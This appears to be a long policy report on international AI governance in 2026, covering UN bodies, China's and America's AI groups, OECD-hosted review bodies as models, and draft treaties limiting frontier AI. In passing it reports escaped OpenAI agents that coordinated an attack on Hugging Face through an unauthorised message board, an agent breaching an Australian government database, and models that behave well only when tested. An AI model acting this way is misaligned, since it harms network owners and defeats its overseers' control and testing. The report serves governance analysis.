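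The panel's members serve for three years and review existing research instead of doing their own. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Brookings noted that they made no policy recommendations in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel can also respond to events. By late September it had published an account of OpenAI's escaped agents, which had coordinated their July attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). American and Chinese officials could both use such an account without relying on each other's version.

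The Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. The first was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was never meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported, and it set no rules. Its most substantial product was the panel's report. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.

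The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Experts at a Brookings meeting later that month were cautiously positive about the Dialogue, though some found the discussion too abstract.

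In more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This makes a UN safety accord harder to reach, because many governments will probably want computing power and training in return for supporting limits on dangerous models. Time is also short, as the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

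### The Security Council takes up loss of control

France used its chairmanship of the Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting on AI on the 23rd. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

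Bengio spoke first, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted more openness about AI accidents, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported, but they asked for different things:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast reporting, and secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share new threats.
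- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a notification system for incidents significant to global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let countries verify one another's commitments.

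The governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN. The EU has no seat on the Council, so his speech came closest to a European position. Russia, which did not fully side with either the United States or China, wanted each state to decide its own controls but supported talks between governments if they proceeded by consensus.

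Unlike the panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can bind every UN member at once. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups, and no parliament had to ratify it. A similar resolution could require every state to report serious AI incidents, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto one. The Council is therefore an unlikely place for Washington and Beijing to settle their differences, but it could be very useful afterwards for extending a rule they had both accepted to all countries.

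### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

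Guterres gave the Security Council more detail the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Aviation is probably the most helpful comparison. A UN agency sets the standards and national regulators apply them, so no world authority has to license each aircraft.

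None of the three powers appears to have formally answered the call by early December, but their earlier positions suggest how they would respond. The United States would almost certainly refuse, since Trump had said again in Shenzhen four days before that he opposed global regulation. The EU is the most likely to agree, because the Commission's president signed the Call for Control in September. China is harder to predict. It accepts oversight within the UN in principle, but independent oversight might mean foreign experts inside Chinese laboratories, and Beijing has given little sign that it would allow this.

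Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The Dialogue's session in May 2027 is the obvious place to negotiate, but it lasts only two days.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI might become limited to a few countries and companies. President Xi promoted the proposal at the APEC summit that autumn, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. China describes the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". The organization's tentative headquarters is in Shanghai.

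At the July 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed world AI organization. Chinese officials said the work was speeding up, but states usually have to ratify a founding agreement before the new organization can start operating. That can happen quickly. More than 30 countries signed the convention for another Chinese initiative, the International Organization for Mediation, in May 2025, and it opened in Hong Kong that October.

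The experts at the Brookings meeting said the project was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that its signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. Some thought Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than the government had through diplomacy. These were mostly Western observers judging the project within days of the signing, and a new organisation can add members and duties later. Still, China says the organisation's purpose is to provide access to AI, and nothing announced so far would limit a dangerous model or let anyone inspect one.

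The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other materials for AI. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The American official Jacob Helberg said there that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation is a safety accord. Several experts at the Brookings meeting feared that the two groups would push countries into opposing camps.

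### Should everyone have a seat?

The argument for universal membership is that other initiatives leave many countries out. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and that only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. China emphasizes this, and its envoy Fu Cong told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine global AI governance, as Zhang (2024) reported in *China’s envoy*. In this view, the OECD and the G7 write rules for people who have no say in them.

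Safety is a stronger argument than fairness. An escaped AI agent can attack a network in any country, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can rent computers in another. In July, for example, American AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). A rule that omitted either country would have covered only the attack or only the defense.

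American officials object that a world body would take decisions away from governments that answer to voters. The panel's own figures support their case, since nearly all UN members have little of the computing power that a limit on training would restrict and could vote for a strict limit while giving up almost nothing. Authoritarian governments could also use talks on "safe" AI to win approval for censorship. But these are objections to a UN body with power over American companies. They apply much less to a panel that only reviews research, and the United States voted against that as well.

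Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Washington had few allies in its view that governments should not set ground rules. The vote on the panel supports that, but 34 countries joined the American statement in June, which suggests that many governments like the promise of growth and will sign texts from both camps.

Those who prefer the OECD and similar groups argue that a few willing governments can move faster. Kerry and colleagues called attempts to centralise AI governance premature, because the technology changes quickly and no single body has all the expertise. They prefer many overlapping groups, so that others can continue when one fails. They compare this to the internet, which runs on standards from several organisations and has no central governing body. The OECD's record partly supports the claim about speed, since its experts needed about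 a year to produce principles that the G20 then took up. The UN took 22 months from the proposal for a panel to the panel's first report, which is slower but not slow enough to rule out the UN process. The greater weakness of the OECD approach is that it suits like-minded countries, and the United States and China are not like-minded.

### How one incident rule would fare

An incident in Australia shows why the choice of venue matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Nobody told the government until months later, according to The News International, and the prime minister disclosed the breach on the day of the Security Council meeting.

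A rule could require a developer to tell its own government within 24 hours of its AI entering a foreign network without permission, and require that government to then warn the country affected.

| Venue | How it could adopt the rule | An American system enters an Australian network | A Chinese system enters an Australian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | By vote, as a recommendation | Australia gets a warning if Washington chooses to comply | Australia gets a warning if Beijing chooses to comply |
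| UN Security Council | By binding resolution, if no permanent member vetoes it | Washington must warn Australia | Beijing must warn Australia |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear until it starts work | Not covered, because the United States is outside | Not covered unless Australia joined or the rule protected outsiders |
| OECD | By recommendation or binding decision, if no member objects | Covered if the United States accepts the rule | Not covered unless China adheres |
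| US-China incident channel | By agreement between the two governments | Not covered | Not covered, though Washington might pass on a warning |

The OECD looks like the best place to write the rule. It already has definitions and a common reporting format, and the United States and Australia are both members. Under an OECD rule, Australia could have received its warning months earlier, but only if the United States had accepted the rule and legally required OpenAI to report. The UN would be a worse place to draft the rule, since some of its 193 members might want to define "incident" to include political speech they dislike. But only the UN could then offer the finished rule to almost every country.

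China might well reject a text it had no part in writing. The OECD and the UN already cooperate on assessing AI risks, so they could invite Chinese specialists to help with the technical definitions before any government votes. The experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific issue, such as responding to incidents involving open models. Two months later, the two governments promised their incident channel. If they agree on which accidents to report through it, their threshold would be a sensible starting point for a rule that also protects Australia.

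## How bodies based at the OECD brought China into money-laundering and tax rules

China is not a member of the OECD, but since 2007 it has belonged to a separate body at the OECD's Paris headquarters that examines how governments fight money laundering. It also exchanges bank data under an OECD standard that the United States has not adopted. It has not joined the OECD's convention against bribery.

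| Arrangement | China | United States | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | Member since 2007 | Founding member | Officials from other countries | Public listing, which makes banks wary |
| Global Forum on tax transparency | Member | Member | Officials from other countries | A poor published rating |
| Automatic exchange of bank data | Takes part since 2018 | Runs its own system | The Global Forum | A poor published rating |
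| Minimum tax of 2021 | Agreed to it, but appears to have no national law yet | Its companies are exempt from the main rules | Officials from other countries | Other countries can collect the missing tax |
| Anti-Bribery Convention | Not a party | Party | Officials from other parties | Critical published reports |

### How the Financial Action Task Force grew from the G7

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards that governments carry out through their own laws, though no treaty obliges them to. FATF uses offices at OECD headquarters and occasionally OECD staff, but it is not part of the OECD (Congressional Research Service, 2008), so it could choose its own members. It now has 40, and nine regional bodies help to apply its standards in more than 200 jurisdictions.

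FATF admitted China as an observer in February 2005, after the Chinese government had promised to adopt the standards and undergo an evaluation. It did so even though many experts considered China a haven for money launderers and a European regulator had called China's part in international efforts "minimal", according to *FATF invite for China*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net. China's first money-laundering law and its full membership both date from 2007, according to Caixin Global's *China Gets Passing Grade From International Review of Its Anti-Money Laundering Efforts* (2019).

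FATF asked China to accept technical standards and outside review, but not to endorse a statement of democratic values like the one in the OECD's AI Recommendation. China also had its own reasons to join, since its leaders wanted to stop corrupt officials from moving money abroad and its banks were expanding overseas. China went from observer to member in little more than two years, but it joined 18 years after FATF began, and an AI accord probably cannot wait that long.

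China has remained a member of FATF even as its relations with the United States have worsened. It sent officials from its central bank, prosecutors' office and two ministries to FATF's October 2025 meeting, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Fourth Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV*. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but recently hosted FATF's ministers in Washington.

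### How a mutual evaluation works

FATF's main tool is the mutual evaluation, in which officials from some countries examine the laws and practices of another. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe the process, which takes well over a year:

1. At least six months before the visit, FATF's staff and the country settle a timetable. The country sends in its evidence, and the evaluators can ask for any document they consider necessary.
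2. FATF confirms a team of about five experts from other member countries, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement.
3. The team visits the country for about ten working days to clear up open questions and judge whether the system works.
4. The team writes its report, outside reviewers comment on it and the country can dispute the findings. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the final discussion.
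5. FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting, which has the last word on its content.

Evaluators grade a country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws and institutions, and on 11 goals, which measure whether those laws have any effect. A government cannot get top marks just by passing a good law, because the evaluators also look at prosecutions, confiscated money and how police use banks' reports. In the current round, each country then receives a list of reforms to complete within three years, according to FATF (2026).

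Staff of the International Monetary Fund led China's last full evaluation, which FATF published in April 2019. According to FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), legal gaps helped people hide who really owned a company, and China carried out UN financial sanctions poorly. China received one of the two failing grades, "partially compliant" or "non-compliant", on 18 of the 40 recommendations. Under that round's rules, 20 such grades would have sent it into the process that can end in public listing. A Chinese regulator described the result to Caixin Global as a relief.

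China then changed some of its rules. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) records that in October 2021 FATF raised China's grades on subjects including the criminal offence of money laundering, wire transfers and banks' internal controls. A table in FATF's follow-up report (2022) shows that the number of failing grades had fallen by half, to nine, but six of those were still "non-compliant". They covered company ownership and the UN sanctions meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. China thus moved faster on bank procedures than on sanctions that affect its dealings with North Korea and Iran, perhaps partly because of its diplomatic interests.

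The United States and China both face review in the current round. Evaluators visited the United States in March 2026, according to FATF (2026). FATF's page *Eurasian Group (EAG)* gives August 2026 as the possible date of the visit to China and February 2027 for the plenary discussion. China's revised money-laundering law took effect in January 2025.

### What a place on FATF's lists costs

FATF updates two public lists three times a year. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. It had 22 entries after the June 2026 meeting. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about its slow reforms, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

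The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limiting financial dealings, and to make banks check business with Myanmar more carefully, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported.

The grey list places no formal duties on banks. FATF (2026) does not call for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries and discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. But many banks build the lists into their compliance software, and some governments have written them into law. British law required extra checks for grey-listed countries until 30 June 2026, when the government limited the automatic duty to the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

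Economists have found the effect of grey-listing hard to measure, because countries on the list already have problems that might put investors off. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It uses lasso, a statistical method, to select the most relevant control variables from a long list that includes growth, credit ratings and American interest rates. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country.

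Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect, with inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and combined a related machine-learning method with a comparison of flows just before and just after FATF published its decision. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after FATF removed them from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

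Some earlier research found little or no effect, partly because it relied on yearly data that can hide a sudden drop. Collin, Cook and Soramaki's study of international payment messages, which both papers discuss, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. It is fairly well established that listing reduces inflows, but not by how much. These losses do not prove that listing reduces crime, because some money may move to informal channels and a government may pass laws mainly to get off the list.

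The results are a weak guide to what listing would do to China. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging economies that are relatively open to trade and foreign capital. FATF has listed middle-sized economies such as Turkey and South Africa, but none close to the size of China or the United States. FATF decides by consensus, so a powerful member would be hard to list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on either list.

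### Tax reviews and the exchange of bank data

A second review body hosted by the OECD, the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, examines how countries share tax information. Its more than 160 member jurisdictions, including China, take part on an equal footing whether or not they belong to the OECD. Reviewers check whether a country can find out who owns a company or bank account and pass the information to a foreign tax office that asks for it. They also question countries that have sent it requests, so its government cannot easily hide late or missing replies.

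China joined this work but protected its interests. At the G20's London summit in 2009, it resisted a list of tax havens that might have included Hong Kong and Macau. The list the OECD published that day mentioned them only in a footnote, which said they had committed to the standard.

The OECD's Common Reporting Standard of 2014 goes further, because tax offices no longer have to request the data. Each year, banks identify accounts that belong to residents of other countries and report the balances and income to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the account holders' home countries. The first countries began exchanging data in 2017, and China followed in 2018. The United States relies instead on a 2010 law that imposes a 30 percent tax on certain American income of foreign banks that do not report accounts held by Americans. China can therefore accept an OECD standard that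 the United States declines, at least when the standard helps China find its own citizens' money.

### How the United States left the minimum-tax deal

The minimum-tax deal of 2021 was more ambitious. It set a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies, wherever they booked them. If a French company books profits on an island that taxes them at 5 percent, the island can collect the missing 10 percent itself. If it does not, France can, and if France does not either, other countries where the company operates can. A government that stays out therefore cannot protect its companies from the tax and gives up revenue to governments that take part. More than 65 countries have begun to apply the rules, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

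The United States answered this pressure with threats of its own. President Trump ordered on taking office in January 2025 that the deal would have "no force or effect" for the country, according to the Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Members of Congress then proposed a tax aimed at countries whose rules they considered unfair. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules, and in return the lawmakers dropped the retaliatory tax, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*.

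The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiates these rules, including China, approved the exemption on 5 January 2026. The stated reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. According to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, American companies still owe any top-up tax in the country where they book the profit, but if that country does not collect it, neither the United States nor third countries will do so under the deal.

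The European Commission welcomed the result as a way to stabilise the system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, called it flawed but better than abandoning the tax. That is a reasonable judgement for tax, where each company that still pays adds some revenue. The same compromise would not work for an AI accord, because exempting American laboratories would leave out many of the most capable models, and China would then have little reason to restrain its own.

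### Why the Anti-Bribery Convention is a warning

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires member countries to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. All OECD members and several other countries, including Brazil and South Africa, have joined. China has not joined, although it made such bribery a crime in 2011. Outsiders know of few, if any, cases in which China has prosecuted a company for it.

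Reviewers for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention visit each party, and the party cannot veto their published report. China has not joined that convention. It belongs to the UN Convention against Corruption, under which a government can keep most of its review private. The stricter procedure may have put Beijing off, but China also has a commercial reason to stay out, because a company whose government punishes foreign bribery can lose contracts to a rival whose government does not. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977 and later pushed for the OECD convention largely because its exporters complained about that disadvantage. AI developers make a similar complaint about safety when they say they cannot slow down alone.

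In one British case, this kind of review led to a stronger law but did not reverse a decision defended on security grounds. In December 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia, and the government argued that continuing would endanger national security. The convention's reviewers criticised the United Kingdom publicly, and in 2010 it passed a much stronger bribery law. But the prosecutors did not reopen the Saudi investigation.

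### The proposal to copy FATF for AI

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, argues that the G7's Hiroshima process on AI could grow as FATF did. Like FATF, the process began with a few rich democracies and a set of principles, and China is still not part of it. FATF's standards require each country to have a financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments and works with its foreign counterparts. Shankar wants national AI safety institutes to play a similar part, and regional bodies to adapt the standards to local risks.

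An AI body on this model would examine governments, whereas the Hiroshima reporting framework only collects unchecked reports that companies write about themselves. Evaluators could ask whether a country's regulator can demand safety tests, whether it has enough staff to understand them, and what it did after the last serious accident. Other proposals would go further, certifying states and restricting trade with those that fail.

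Shankar is more cautious about lists. He suggests that governments might limit access to advanced AI systems, or to the cloud computing behind them, in countries where the use of AI seems too risky, but says the G7 would first need to align its own policies much more closely. He also notes complaints that FATF makes too many demands and reacts slowly to new crimes, which would be a bigger problem in a field that changes as fast as AI.

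### Where the comparison breaks down

FATF's lists work because banks enforce them. A bank in Singapore needs access to dollar payments, and American authorities can fine it heavily or cut it off, so it has good reason to be careful with listed countries. In AI, the nearest equivalents to the banks are the companies that sell advanced chips and cloud computing. Most of the important ones are American or depend on American technology. If they enforced a list, Beijing would probably see it as disguised American export controls.

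Money laundering also gives most governments no strategic advantage. A stronger AI model might help a country win a war or dominate an industry, so its government has more to lose by complying with an AI accord. FATF's record suggests how much this matters, because listing has not persuaded the governments that gain most from breaking the rules. Iran and North Korea use hidden payments to get around sanctions, and both were on the black list in early 2021 and are still there.

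Evidence about AI models would also be harder to obtain. FATF's evaluators can read a law, count convictions and examine the file of a closed case. An unreleased AI model has no comparable public record, and its developer and government both have reasons to keep outsiders away from it. Evaluators with ten days in the country might find the regulator competent and never learn that a laboratory had secretly trained a dangerous model.

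Supporters of peer review reasonably reply that a review of national oversight could begin without access to any model. Evaluators could ask both governments which office receives incident reports, how quickly it must act and how many reports it received last year. They could also question a country's partners, as the Global Forum does. If an American AI agent entered an Australian government network, Australia could tell the evaluators whether and when the United States had warned it.

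Both the United States and China would find such a review uncomfortable. Evaluators would probably criticise the United States for relying on voluntary testing and China for having no regulator independent of the party leadership. But both governments have accepted published criticism from FATF. They might accept the findings more easily if staff from a third organisation led the team, as the IMF did for China's evaluation in 2019. However, governments supply much of the evidence and could leave out their worst cases.

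### What the OECD could host

The OECD has experienced reviewers, agreed definitions of AI incidents, and the United States as a member. It has worked best with China where Beijing could join a body without accepting the OECD as a whole. The most promising arrangement is therefore a separate body with its own members that uses OECD offices and staff, as FATF does. China could begin as an observer in return for agreeing to a review. The Global Partnership on AI would be a poor substitute under its current entry rules.

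The new body would also need a mandate that did not come from the OECD alone. The G20 gave the tax work its mandate, so China had a say from the start. Britain's coming G20 presidency is a chance to seek a similar mandate for AI, despite American objections. A narrow request for reviews of how governments handle AI incidents would fit the channel that the United States and China have already promised.

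The case against the OECD as convener is strongest on security, which lies outside its founding aims. Beijing may also regard its staff as too close to Western governments. The OECD could not credibly inspect military systems or punish a great power. Peer reviewers also could not confirm that a country was keeping to a limit on training compute, because that would take evidence from data centres, which neither FATF nor the Global Forum has ever had to collect.

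## Draft treaties to limit or halt the most advanced AI

Peer reviews of government oversight would still let companies build stronger models, but other proposals, none of them in force, would limit the models themselves. The most sweeping, a draft treaty from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a halt to the training of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Campaigners have asked for narrower bans aimed at particular dangers, and OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits that could rise over time.

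### The draft superintelligence treaty

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The White House uses the term far more broadly.

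Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could admit other powers later. Until then, the EU and its member states would have to follow rules that the United States and China could change without them.

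The central rule is a set of limits on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

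The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold common elsewhere. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier example would reach it in under three hours. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Arms control offers precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

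To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find these groups and register their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies could keep their chips and run existing models on them, under continuous inspection.

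The draft also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The draft therefore bans or controls work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train models across scattered sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

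American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. These measures might not be lawful in the United States. Since 1946, the US government has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech.

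### Breach and exit

Under the draft, governments would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. An accused country could not claim a harmless purpose as a defence. The parties would first try to settle the dispute, then turn to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt the project directly. Keeping chips in known places would make this easier, and the technical body could require devices that let the Council switch chips off remotely.

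But the Council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a joint decision against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and power to retaliate.

A country that left the treaty would, like any non-party, be unable to buy AI chips, and the remaining parties would try by other means to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. They would therefore require the Council's approval for every transfer of chipmaking equipment and let the Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The halt would have no fixed end, but governments might lift it once researchers had a record, over years, of solving the problem of controlling AI systems.

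Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work technically if governments adopted it in 2025, but one of its assumptions has since become weaker. They assumed that running the models of that time would do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. Such a system could search for better training methods without breaking a compute limit. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive and might become impossible.

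### Red lines for particular dangers

A shorter agreement could ban specific uses of AI and specific behaviour by AI systems. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and individual staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments will almost certainly miss that date. Guterres later called for a broader framework by November 2027.

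The organisers, among them the French safety centre CeSIA, gave examples but left the choice to governments. A ban on uses might cover mass surveillance or AI control of nuclear weapons. A ban on behaviour might cover systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. The United States and China already share one such red line, the non-binding Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The ban Amodei suggested to the Security Council, on using AI to develop biological weapons, would be another.

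Red lines are easier to accept than a halt because companies could keep improving their models, but they are harder to apply than a compute limit. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do before training it, so a developer may discover that a model has crossed a line only after building it. Tests may also miss the problem, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

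### OpenAI's movable ceiling

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not ask for a halt, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers could pass each limit once they showed they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

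That criticism is a little harsh, because Pachocki had been more specific eight days earlier. He wanted developers to stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading models' written reasoning. But he did not set the limit either, and the proposal restrains no one until somebody does.

His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both correct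 tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. The two models in the example have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50 percent on the same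 assumption, but he does not know what they will be. Models with similar losses can therefore have very different abilities, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit.

Governments would also have little time to choose one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one.

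A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a limit on compute. When researchers find a more efficient way to train a model, its loss falls even if they use no more computation. A limit on loss would catch that improvement, while the MIRI draft needs a separate ban on research to prevent it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that disclosing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

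### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he praised loss as a research tool but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

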